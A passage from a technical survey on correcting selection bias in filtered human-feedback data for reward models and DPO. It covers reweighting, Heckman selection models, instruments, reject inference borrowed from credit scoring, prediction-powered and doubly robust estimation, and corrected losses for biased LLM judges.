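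On separate science, mathematics and coding comparisons, the weights reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.693, so the unweighted model was only slightly better than guessing. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also helped models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, each trained for one pass over the data. In this setting, at least, training ended before the weights lost their effect.

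Weighting also worked better than deleting records in a comparison on the same training data. Weighting every record reached a loss of 0.578, while the best of three selection methods reached 0.619. When two of the selection methods kept only a small fraction of the data, they favoured comparisons in which people had preferred the longer response. A developer could therefore replace a filter with weights to avoid a hard threshold, although a weight close to zero has nearly the same effect as deletion.

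These weights were designed to improve performance on a chosen target rather than undo a known filter, so they inherit any bias in the target. Part of the trusted set came from HelpSteer3, whose creators had removed heavily disputed samples. Weights learned from such a set could favour records that match the consensus and reduce the influence of sincere minority views.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used weights much closer to those in surveys. Using PRISM, a dataset that records the demographics of people who rated AI responses, they designed a lottery to choose panels of 145 raters that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, such as age, education and religion. Raters from scarce groups were more likely to be selected, so the researchers used each rater's chance of selection as the rater's weight. They also divided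 each batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights, which kept the size of training updates stable.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and compared them on 75 principles drawn from a representative US panel. Models trained with the weights consistently ranked above those trained without them. Models trained on data from a single panel of 145 people ranked higher still, despite using less data. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that changing the data can work better than weighting the loss. However, the study corrected for an unrepresentative pool of raters and did not test a filter.

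In the dialect example, the developer could do the same by training on a random half of the kept mainstream comparisons. The resulting 3,600 mainstream and 400 dialect records would have the original proportions without weights. However, the dataset would have only 4,000 records, compared with an effective sample size of about 7,270 under weighting.

How often each pair of responses appears in the data can affect the result of DPO, even when data is unlimited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which the model is too limited to represent people's preferences exactly. Depending on the pair frequencies, DPO moves the model in the desired direction, in the opposite direction or not at all. If a filter changed these frequencies, correct weights would restore them, but the model might not improve, because DPO could also fail with the original frequencies.

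## Modelling the filter and the preference together

Reweighting fails when a filter's decisions depend on the label or on something the dataset does not record. Economists handle this case by writing one equation for whether a record survives the filter and another for its outcome, and letting the unrecorded causes of the two be correlated. An analyst who can estimate that correlation can subtract the bias.

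The economist James Heckman set out the standard version in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). Cook, Lee and Newberger retell the classic example, the effect of education on married women's wages, in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (2021). Researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. Women with little education tend to take jobs only if they expect unusually good pay, so the data overstate what such women would typically earn and understate how much education raises wages.

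### Two equations

Suppose that people rate single responses on a numerical scale and a filter keeps some of the ratings. Heckman's model has a selection equation and an outcome equation:

the filter keeps the record if *z*γ + *u* > 0

rating = *x*β + ε

*z* holds the recorded features that affect whether the filter keeps a record, *x* holds those that affect the rating, and γ and β are their coefficients. The errors *u* and ε stand for the unrecorded causes of the filter's decision and of the rating. The model assumes that *u* and ε are jointly normal, with correlation ρ and standard deviations 1 and σ. If ρ is 0, only selection on observables remains. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded causes that make the filter more likely to keep a record also tend to go with higher ratings.

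The average rating among kept records is then

*x*β + ρσλ(*z*γ), where λ(*t*) = φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*)

Here φ(*t*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *t* and Φ(*t*) is the area under the curve to the left of *t*, so Φ(*z*γ) is the keep probability. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is close to 0 when the filter keeps nearly everything and grows as the filter becomes stricter.

Suppose two kinds of response both have a true average rating of 3, with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The filter keeps 75% of the ratings for the first kind, so λ is 0.42 and the kept ratings average 3.21. It keeps only 20% of the ratings for the second kind, so λ is 1.40 and the kept ratings average 3.70. The second kind looks about half a point better because only ratings with unusually favourable unrecorded causes got through. Giving these ratings more weight would not remove the bias, since their average is 0.70 too high.

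### The two-step estimator

Heckman's insight was that an ordinary regression on the kept records goes wrong because it leaves out a variable, λ, which the analyst can estimate. His procedure has two steps:

1. Fit a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal curve, to predict whether the filter kept each record. This step uses the kept and the rejected records. Then calculate λ for each kept record.
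2. Regress the kept ratings on *x* and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients describe ratings in the whole population. To predict a rating, use *x*β and leave λ out.

The alternative is to fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which is more precise if the errors are normal but less robust if they are not. Researchers once chose the two-step method because it cost much less to compute. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, quote Heckman's figures from 1976, when the two-step method cost $15 of computing and maximum likelihood cost $700.

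The first step requires the features of the rejected records. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) gives the example of university admissions. Nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have done at college, but their test scores are on file, and the correction uses those scores. A developer likewise needs the features in *z* for every rejected record, or at least the numbers kept and rejected for each combination of features, but not the human labels. If the developer deleted the rejected records completely, the selection equation cannot be fitted and the method cannot be used.

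### The version for choices

The two-step method does not carry over to choices between two responses, which make up most human feedback. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 criminology articles that used Heckman's correction and found several that had applied it to yes-or-no outcomes, for which it has no simple equivalent. A developer who added λ as an extra input to a reward model with the usual logistic loss would make the same mistake.

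Van de Ven and van Praag (1981), in *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance*, used a model suited to such outcomes, probit with sample selection. Applied to comparisons, its outcome equation would be

the person prefers A if (*r*_A − *r*_B) + ε > 0

with σ fixed at 1. The manual for Stata's *heckprobit*, a command that fits this model, gives the probability of each kind of record. In the notation used here, they are:

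| Record | Probability under the model |
|---|---|
| Kept, with a label for A | Φ₂(*r*_A − *r*_B, *z*γ; ρ) |
| Kept, with a label for B | Φ₂(*r*_B − *r*_A, *z*γ; −ρ) |
| Rejected | 1 − Φ(*z*γ) |

Φ₂(*a*, *b*; ρ) is the chance that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below *a* and *b* respectively. The developer finds the values of the rewards, γ and ρ that make the whole dataset most probable. Using the normal curve instead of the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve changes the scale of the rewards but has little effect on the predicted shares.

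A and B need a fixed meaning, such as A for the brief response and B for the long one. Swapping them reverses the sign of ρ, so if the developer assigned the letters at random, the estimated correlation would be close to 0 and the model would not detect the bias.

The model suits filters whose decisions depend only partly on the label, such as those that combine several rules. The model is unnecessary for a strict agreement filter if the developer has the texts and can reproduce the judge's verdicts.

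In the example of brief and long answers, the filter kept 3,000 "brief" labels and 4,500 "long" ones and rejected 2,500 records. If people are evenly split, the model describes this filter with ρ of about −0.57. But other values of ρ fit the three counts equally well, and each implies a different split of opinion:

| Assumed ρ | Implied share preferring brief |
|---|---|
| −1 | 55% |
| −0.57 | 50% |
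| −0.5 | 49% |
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 30% |

When no better information exists, Cook and colleagues recommend fixing ρ at several plausible values and reporting how the results change. To estimate ρ instead, the developer needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether the filter keeps a record but not what the person prefers.

### How an instrument helps

Suppose the two averages in the ratings example, 3.21 and 3.70, came from a single kind of response, and the developer randomly applied a lenient threshold to half of the ratings and a strict one to the rest. The true average must be the same in both halves. The observed average rises by 0.49 while λ rises by 0.98, so ρσ is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5λ from either observed average gives the true average, 3.

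The same reasoning works for choices. Suppose the developer sends 10,000 comparisons through the original filter and another 10,000, chosen at random, through a looser version of it. If the model is right, the results will look like this:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kept "brief" labels | 3,000 | 4,118 |
| Kept "long" labels | 4,500 | 4,882 |
| Rejected records | 2,500 | 1,000 |
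| Apparent share preferring brief | 40% | 46% |

The share favouring brevity rises as the filter deletes less, whereas it would be the same at both thresholds if the filter were neutral. Only a true share of 50% and ρ = −0.57 fit both columns. In effect, the model extrapolates from batches with 75% and 90% of the records kept to one with 100% kept, and the normal curve determines the shape of that extrapolation.

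### Candidate instruments in a feedback pipeline

Howe suggests that machine-learning projects may already have usable instruments, such as a record's annotator or batch, or deliberate randomness in deciding which data to collect. The annotator is a poor instrument for human feedback because annotators have different preferences. Three other candidates look more promising, but they are untested proposals.

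A randomised threshold is the cleanest candidate, because a random number cannot affect what a person prefers and the judge's leanings stay the same. It stops being valid if staff loosen the threshold for batches that look good, or change it when a new group of annotators starts. It also fails if annotators know the threshold and earn more when their labels pass, because they may then choose what they expect the judge to approve. A developer who is free to randomise can more simply let a random fraction of records through regardless of the judge's score, which answers the same question without assuming normal errors. The model is more useful for past data in which a threshold happened to vary at random.

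Random assignment of records to different judges can serve as an instrument for selection if the filter runs after labelling, because the choice of judge then cannot change a preference that the person has already recorded. The assignment has to be random, but pipelines often route records by language, topic or cost. A developer who sends difficult prompts to a more expensive judge is comparing different prompts as well as different judges. Flipping disputed labels would also invalidate the instrument, because the judge would then alter the recorded outcome. If disputed records go to a second judge, the analysis must use the original assignment. Very similar judges provide a valid but nearly useless instrument, since they keep almost the same records.

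Randomising the order in which the judge sees the responses changes some verdicts, because a judge with position bias favours the response it sees first. The annotator must have seen the responses in a separately randomised order, since people may favour the first response too. A developer who runs the judge in both orders and combines the verdicts removes this variation. Newer judges also provide less usable variation, since Mikhailov and colleagues found them much less sensitive to order.

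Order also fits Heckman's model badly when the filter requires agreement. Suppose that people are evenly split and the developer shows the judge 5,000 pairs with the brief response first and 5,000 with the long one first:

| | Brief response first | Long response first |
|---|---|---|
| Kept "brief" labels | 1,750 | 1,250 |
| Kept "long" labels | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Total kept | 3,750 | 3,750 |

The filter keeps the same number either way, so order would have no effect in the selection equation, but the counts are still informative. If the judge picks the first response whenever its verdict depends on order, the extra 500 "brief" labels in one column and the extra 500 "long" labels in the other all come from pairs where order matters. The filter in effect keeps or drops those pairs at random, and the counts show that people split evenly on them. This comparison doesn't assume normal errors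 or use rejected records, and requires only that the order be recorded for each kept pair. However, it covers only the fifth of pairs on which order matters. These are probably close calls, so opinion on them may differ from opinion on the rest.

### Several decision-makers

Most research on using different decision-makers as an instrument is about courts and lending. Researchers can observe whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a court judge grants bail. Some court judges are stricter than others, and courts often assign cases more or less at random, so one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. Earlier studies used this variation to compare algorithms' recommendations with court judges' decisions.

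Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, put the idea on a formal footing without assuming normal errors. Their conditions for a valid instrument are that the decision-makers differ systematically, that assignment is unrelated to the outcome and its hidden causes once recorded features are taken into account, and that the decision-maker affects only whether the outcome becomes visible. Under one further assumption, they recover the true share exactly. With two learned judges who each receive 10,000 similar comparisons, their formula amounts to

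share preferring brief = difference in kept "brief" labels / difference in all kept labels

The further assumption is that the decision-maker's effect on what gets kept is unrelated to the outcome. Here, this means that the additional records the lenient judge keeps must have the same split of opinion as the full set. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if this assumption holds, and they consider it too strong for many applications.

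Biased learned judges can easily violate it. Suppose one judge keeps 60% of "brief" labels and 90% of "long" ones, as before, and the other keeps 90% of both. The second judge keeps 1,500 more records, all with "brief" labels, so the formula gives a share of 1,500/1,500, or 100%, when the true share is 50%. Probit with selection comes closer, but it fits these counts only with ρ = −1 and a share of 55%, because the model allows the judges to differ in strictness but not in the direction of their bias. In the earlier example with two thresholds, where probit with selection was right, the formula would give 1,118/1,500, or about 75%.

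When the assumption fails, Chen and colleagues calculate a range of possible answers and train a classifier to perform well across it. Even a simple version of that approach is safer here. The first judge's counts are consistent with a share from 30% to 55%, and the second's with 45% to 55%, so random assignment is enough to place the true share between 45% and 55%.

### A test with neural networks

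Howe's simulation of selected data also tested Heckman's correction. Howe replaced *x*β in the outcome equation with a neural network and left the selection equation linear. The simulation generated 2,000 points from a known curve with random noise and kept about half, with points at one end of the curve much less likely to be kept. An ensemble of five networks then produced intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes. The table shows the percentage of outcomes these intervals contained in the thinly sampled region when the error correlation was 0.9.

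| Method | With an instrument | Without an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Joint maximum likelihood | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With an instrument, both corrections came close to 90%, while weighting by the exact keep probabilities reached 43.1%. The two-step method's average prediction was off by 0.002, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary ensemble, in data where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. A network with the same structure but with ρ fixed at 0 reached 69.3%, so the improvement came from modelling the correlation, not from adding the selection equation.

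Without an instrument, joint maximum likelihood was badly biased, although its 84.7% coverage alone would have made it look nearly correct. Its average prediction was off by 0.582, and it estimated ρ as 0.14 instead of 0.9. Its intervals still contained most outcomes because the five networks disagreed so much that the intervals became very wide.

The two-step method's coverage fell from 88.9% to 40.3% without the instrument, but this drop somewhat overstates how much the instrument's information helps. Removing the instrument also changed the data, because the hidden cause then accounted for more of the selection. The ordinary ensemble's coverage also fell by more than half.

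Joint maximum likelihood also needed a special training schedule, in which Howe held ρ at 0 for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data. Otherwise the flexible network absorbed the bias into its predictions, and in one trial it estimated ρ at 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Howe therefore recommends the two-step method as the default. That advice does not help with binary preferences, for which the joint likelihood is standard. A large reward model might absorb the bias in the same way.

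Howe also ran tests on real data about California house prices and wine quality, deleting half of the outcomes by an artificial rule that included a random instrument. The measure was calibration error, the average gap between the coverage that a model promises and the coverage it delivers. These are the results for the thinly sampled regions:

| Method | California housing | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
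| Ordinary ensemble | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Exact importance weights | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| Gaussian process | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Two-step correction | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Ensemble trained on all the data | 0.026 | 0.049 |

The two-step correction had the lowest error of any method that did not see the deleted outcomes, but on the wine data it was only slightly better than the Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Some simpler methods matched the correction's raw coverage by making their intervals too wide everywhere. In the well-sampled part of the housing data, for example, the Gaussian process's 90% intervals contained 98% of outcomes.

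These results support the theory more than they support using the method on human feedback. A single author ran the experiments, none of them involved preferences, and all the outcomes were numerical. The synthetic data had exactly the normal errors that the correction assumes, and Howe built a valid instrument into both the synthetic data and the deletion rule for the real data. A developer would have to find an instrument and argue that it is valid.

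### Why economists are cautious

Heckman's model can produce an estimate without an instrument because λ is a curve, while the effects of the features in *x* are straight lines. But the curve is nearly straight over much of its range. As the keep probability rises from 16% to 50%, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.80 and stays within about 0.02 of a straight line. If *x* and *z* contain the same features, the regression can hardly separate the filter's effect from the effects of those features, a problem known as collinearity. Bushway and colleagues cite sentencing studies in which λ correlated at 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime.

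Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 observations with a true ρ of −0.7. With an instrument, they estimated ρ at −0.54, with a standard error of 0.15. Without one, the estimate was −0.13, with a standard error of 0.73, which is too imprecise to show even the direction of the bias. They then widened the range of the selection variable so that the model kept nearly all the observations at one end and almost none at the other. The estimate improved to −0.77, with a standard error of 0.09, still without an instrument. Observations that are almost certain to be kept have almost no selection bias, so they make the estimate more reliable. Similarly, a filter that passes nearly every coding comparison would leave reliable evidence about coding preferences. Using that evidence to correct other topics requires confidence that the same outcome equation holds for all of them.

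The evidence on non-normal errors is mixed. Toomet and Henningsen tried strongly skewed errors in a related model with two possible outcomes. Even with an instrument, the software had trouble reaching a solution, and one intercept was estimated at −0.71 when its true value was 0. Cook and colleagues, however, note that in simulations with non-normal errors, Heckman's estimator is often surprisingly accurate if the instrument is valid. Without a valid instrument, analysts generally cannot test whether the errors are normal, and with feedback filters they may not be. For example, if the unrecorded cause is which of two firms supplied the annotators, its effect will form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

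Cook and colleagues warn against creating an instrument by simply leaving a variable out of the outcome equation, since the results can be less accurate than those of an ordinary regression on the selected data. Bushway and colleagues found potentially valid instruments in only four of the 25 articles they reviewed, and argue that researchers have to justify an instrument from knowledge of the subject. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, propose an algorithm that chooses which features to leave out, partly by how well the resulting model fits the selected data. That may improve predictions, but a good fit to the selected data cannot prove that a feature has no effect on people's preferences. For a feedback filter, a log showing that a random number set the threshold would be much stronger evidence.

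Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, reviewed simulation studies and recommended checking for collinearity before choosing a method. Puhani found that when collinearity is severe, an ordinary regression on the selected records is the most robust of the simple options. Its estimates are biased, but the corrected estimates can vary so much between samples that they are often further from the truth.

An estimated ρ of almost exactly 1 or −1 is a common warning sign. Howe had no instrument when fitting the model to published AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report, and 8 of 13 fits ended at one of those limits. Cook and colleagues note that the fitting procedure can also stop before finding the best solution, and they suggest checking the fit across the whole range of ρ, a check that is useful only with a valid instrument.

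## Predicting the rejected feedback

A developer who deleted the rejected labels but saved the prompts and responses can try to predict those labels. Lenders have long used a similar method, called reject inference, to estimate whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

### How lenders label rejected applicants

A lender trains a scorecard, a model that predicts default, on applicants whose loans it approved. The crudest form of reject inference labels every rejected applicant a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation scores the rejected applicants with the existing scorecard, labels those above a chosen risk as defaulters and the rest as repayers, and retrains on all applicants. Parcelling groups rejected applicants by score and randomly assigns labels within each group at a default rate the lender chooses, usually higher than the rate among approved applicants with the same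 scores.

"Augmentation" can also mean reweighting the approved applicants by their chance of approval. According to *Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* (2010), the literature suggests that this does not appreciably improve logistic and probit models.

Self-labelling repeats the process. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version. The lender labels only the rejected applicants about whom the model is most confident, adds them to the training data, retrains, and continues until few confident predictions remain. The method assumes that approved and rejected applicants are alike, but the lender's screening makes them different. Each round's mistakes also become training data for the next.

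### Why filling in the labels doesn't help

In the example of brief and long answers, 40% of the 7,500 kept labels favour brevity, so a model trained on them predicts the same share for the 2,500 rejected pairs. The table shows the results when the developer fills in the missing labels with this model or with the judge itself.

| Source of the missing labels | "Brief" | "Long" | Overall share preferring brief |
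|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1,000 | 1,500 | 40% |
| Model's more likely answer (hard cutoff) | 0 | 2,500 | 30% |
| Judge's own verdicts | 500 | 2,000 | 35% |
| What people chose | 2,000 | 500 | 50% |

Using the model's probabilities gives the same 40% that the developer started with, but it now appears to be based on 10,000 records instead of 7,500. The other two methods make the error larger.

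Hand and Henley concluded in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) that the features of rejected credit applicants can't help unless the lender adds assumptions. Henley's *Statistical aspects of credit scoring* (1995) gives a short proof for linear regression. The labels that a regression predicts for the rejected applicants lie exactly on its own line, so retraining with them added to the data returns the same model.

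Henley also argues from the likelihood. Under selection on observables, the features of rejected applicants add no information to the data on approved applicants. Selection on unobservables biases estimates made from the approved applicants, and the rejected applicants' features don't show how large the bias is.

If the features of repayers and defaulters each follow a known type of curve, such as a normal distribution, the features of rejected applicants can help to locate the two curves. Henley doubts that credit data fit such curves, and nothing suggests that the text of prompts and responses would fit them better. The other remedy is data on whether some rejected applicants repay when given a loan, which Henley calls a calibration sample.

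Henley measured how much reject inference could gain, using a mail-order company's repayment records that included people a scorecard would have rejected. Each scorecard approved 70% of new applicants. Of those approved, 19.7% defaulted when the scorecard was trained on all earlier applicants, 20.2% when it was trained on only the best-scoring 70%, and 21.1% when it was trained on only the best-scoring 50%. Even perfect reject inference would therefore have lowered the default rate by only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points.

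### A test on randomly approved loans

Most studies of reject inference test it on approved applicants, so their test sets share the bias of the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues ranked a set of models by accuracy on approved applicants and again by accuracy on a representative sample. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.01.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) had a better test, using data on 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, of which the lender had approved 1,967 at random. In this random sample, 66% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of those approved in the normal way.

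They also proposed a more cautious kind of self-labelling. It first discards the rejected applicants who least resemble approved ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who most resemble approved ones, because they add little. A simple logistic model then labels only the applicants it can classify most confidently, adding more defaulters than repayers, and a stronger model trains on the result. The table compares this method with others on the random sample. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, and the default rate is an average over policies that approve 20–40% of applicants.

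| Method | Ranking accuracy | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Cautious self-labelling | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Under the researchers' assumptions about losses, the method was worth about $3 more on a $375 loan than ignoring rejected applicants. In their simulations, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to biased training data.

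This result is consistent with Hand and Henley because the method adds the outside knowledge that rejected applicants default more often, although the largest gain came from the step that discards some rejected applicants. Conditions were also favourable, because the lender had automated its approvals and probably selected mostly on recorded features. In the simulations, Heckman's model did better when a hidden feature overrode more than about 20% of decisions. An agreement filter is an even harder case because it selects on the label itself.

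Kozodoi and colleagues gained far more, about $29 per loan, when they used predicted labels to evaluate a scorecard and choose how many people to approve. They drew random labels for the rejected applicants using probabilities from past scores, which already rated these people as riskier. A feedback developer would need an equally informative source, because probabilities from a reward model trained on the kept data would give 40% again.

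### Correcting the predictions with an audit

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random labelled sample to measure how wrong the predictions are on average and then removes that error:

estimated average = average prediction over all records + average of (label − prediction) over the random sample

The developer in the example can apply this correction to the rejected records alone, since the kept labels are known. The model predicts that 40% of the rejected records favor brevity, but in an audit of 250 of them, 80% do. The average error is therefore 40 points, which brings the estimate for the rejected records to 80%. Because these records are a quarter of the data, the correction raises the overall share from 40% to 50%.

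A constant prediction of 40% adds nothing here, because the audit alone would have given the same 80%. Predictions help when they vary with the labels. If they explained half the variation among the rejected labels, the standard error of the overall share would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 points, as if people had reviewed about 450 records instead of 250.

Poor predictions can add noise instead. A tuned version of the method therefore multiplies the predictions by a constant λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

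estimated average = average label in the sample + λ × (average prediction over the other records − average prediction in the sample)

When λ is 0, the estimate does not use the predictions. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, because the two average predictions differ only by chance.

### Doubly robust estimation

Prediction-powered inference relies on a sample whose selection the developer controlled. Doubly robust estimation extends the idea to data in which the developer has to estimate each record's chance of being kept. If *m*(*x*) is the predicted label and ê(*x*) the estimated keep probability, then

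estimate = average over all records of [ *m*(*x*) + *S* × (*Y* − *m*(*x*)) / ê(*x*) ]

where *S* is 1 for a kept record and 0 for a rejected one. The estimator has two chances of being right. If the predictions are correct, the errors average to zero whatever their weights. If the keep probabilities are correct, the weighted errors cancel the mistakes in the predictions.

The earlier example of recipes and health questions shows both cases. The filter kept 40% of the recipe comparisons and 90% of the health ones. True support for brevity was 70% for recipes and 30% for health questions, or 50% overall. An analyst might mistakenly leave the topic out of either model, predicting 42.3% support for every comparison or a 65% keep probability for every comparison.

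| Predictions | Keep probabilities | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 50% |
| Correct | Ignore topic | 50% |
| Ignore topic | Correct | 50% |
| Ignore topic | Ignore topic | 42.3% |

A doubly robust estimator works if either its predictions of the missing ratings or its selection probabilities are correct. Both fail if the filter selects on the label, so in the example with brief and long answers the estimate stays at 40%. An audit makes the selection probabilities correct, because the developer knows exactly how likely each item was to be sampled. Kim uses a doubly robust estimator that replaces each missing human rating with a language model's rating, then corrects the estimate with a weighted error from the reviewed items.

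Results elsewhere are mixed. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combined human ratings with ratings from language models playing personas, and its doubly robust method had less bias than the alternatives. The method's 95% intervals were reliable when the personas were good and the human sample did not differ too much from the target population. In the Spanish loan data, a doubly robust estimate of the default rate was typically off by 11.7 points, while an estimate that ignored rejected applicants was off by 3.6. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the larger error to the difficulty of prediction with over 2,000 features and to the changes they had to make to fit the method to lending.

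### Sensitivity and specificity

Developers who use a judge to evaluate language models have a similar problem, with many verdicts from the judge and few human labels. An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the judge's error rates. In the running example, sensitivity (*q*₁) is the share of people's "brief" choices on which the judge also picks the brief answer, and specificity (*q*₀) is the same share for "long" choices. If *p* is the share of all verdicts that favour brief answers, then

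true share = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For an agreement filter, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the two keep probabilities, 0.6 and 0.9. The judge picked the brief answer in 3,500 of the 10,000 pairs, so the formula gives 0.25/0.5, or 50%.

The judge's error rates have to come from a random sample, because the judge agrees with every label in the kept data. Its sensitivity and specificity would both appear to be 100% there, and the formula would leave the judge's 35% unchanged. Prediction-powered inference would fail in the same way, because the judge's average error on kept pairs is zero.

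Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance, and that with two possible labels no valid method is more precise than its tuned version. Their formulas show the size of the difference in the example. Suppose the developer has the judge's verdicts on 10,000 comparisons with no human labels, and people label another 250 chosen at random.

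| Method | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 0.5 points | −15 points |
| 250 human labels alone | 3.2 points | None |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 5.2 points | Close to none |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points | None |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points | Close to none |

The older correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge. Its formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.5, so any error in the numerator doubles.

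With the older method, a developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them, provided they stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that they can change a great deal. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the denominator for one judge was 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, tuned prediction-powered inference, calibrated separately for each model, stayed close to its nominal 95% coverage even as the judge got worse. It is therefore risky to correct a filter on one topic or one model's responses using error rates measured on another.

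Small samples remain a problem for every method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that does not report a correction from fewer than 15 human labels. λ is also unreliable in small samples, so the software pulls it toward a more stable value. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a value of 0.27, which fits its modest contribution in the table.

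Arawjo also found that, for many numerical measures of agreement, uncorrected scores are most likely to produce a false positive when agreement between the judge and humans is "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge produces little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

### From averages to reward models

These methods estimate one overall share, but a reward model must be accurate on each kind of comparison. Suppose the predictions for rejected pairs are 20 points too high on health questions and 20 points too low on an equal number of recipe questions. The errors average to zero, so the overall share needs no correction, but a reward model trained on the predictions would learn the wrong preferences on both topics.

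The solution is to correct the training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO:

corrected loss = average loss with the judge's labels − average of *w* × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)

The second average covers only pairs that people labelled, and the weight *w* adjusts for differences between those pairs and the rest. The correction depends on the text of each pair, so it can push the model in one direction on recipes and another on health. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, Xia and colleagues report results close to those from fully human-labelled data. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that image generators trained with a similar correction matched or exceeded those trained on human labels alone.

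The correction has a weakness when the model is large and the human labels are few. On pairs where the judge and the person disagree, the logistic losses for their two labels differ by exactly the reward gap, which has no upper limit. A model that memorises these pairs can keep lowering the corrected loss by widening their gaps without learning anything general.

Noise is a further limit. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if the corrected gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) has to be right on average, its variance generally can't fall below a floor set by the number of human labels. Adding more pairs labelled by the judge doesn't lower that floor. They therefore accept some of the judge's bias in exchange for less noise, giving the human correction a weight of

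*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *V*)

where *B* is the size of the judge's bias in the gradient and *V* is the lowest variance an unbiased method can reach. If *B*² equals *V*, then *a* is one half, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased method. In their experiments with scarce human labels, which included training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this outperformed earlier corrections.

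This compromise could work poorly for a filter that is biased against a small group. *B* measures the bias over all the training data, so a judge that is accurate on mainstream English and badly wrong on a dialect could have a small *B*. The method would then rely on the judge for both.

All these corrections need human labels from a random sample, or from a sample that known weights can make representative. The experiments corrected a judge's labels, and none appears to have tried to recover human labels that a filter had deleted.

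### When silence is not dislike

Users select their own feedback when they respond to some answers and ignore others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on such data, where people may like an answer without copying it. It assumes that a user copies an answer only when they both like it and are inclined to act, and that these two conditions are independent for a given prompt and response.

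ImplicitRM uses one model to estimate the chance that a user likes an answer, and another to estimate the chance that a user who likes it would act, for example by copying it. If these chances are 60% and 30%, the user copies the answer in 18% of cases. The other 82% consist of 42% where the user liked the answer but did nothing and 40% where the user disliked it. ImplicitRM therefore gives an uncopied answer a 51% chance (42/82) of being liked, whereas a naive method would count it as disliked. It trains both models on these probabilities, recalculates them and repeats.

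The researchers prove that the training loss is correct on average if these probabilities are correct, but this condition is hard to meet. Data on how often users copy one kind of answer reveal only the product of the two chances. A 90% chance of liking the answer and a 20% inclination to act also give 18%, so both pairs of estimates fit equally well, and the procedure would leave either pair unchanged. Separating liking from acting therefore depends on the models' assumptions about how each varies from one answer to another.

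To test the method, the researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings, hid many of the ratings by simulating which users would copy an answer, and measured how well each reward model predicted the original ratings. The table gives *R*², the share of variation in the ratings that each model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
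| Inverse-probability weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
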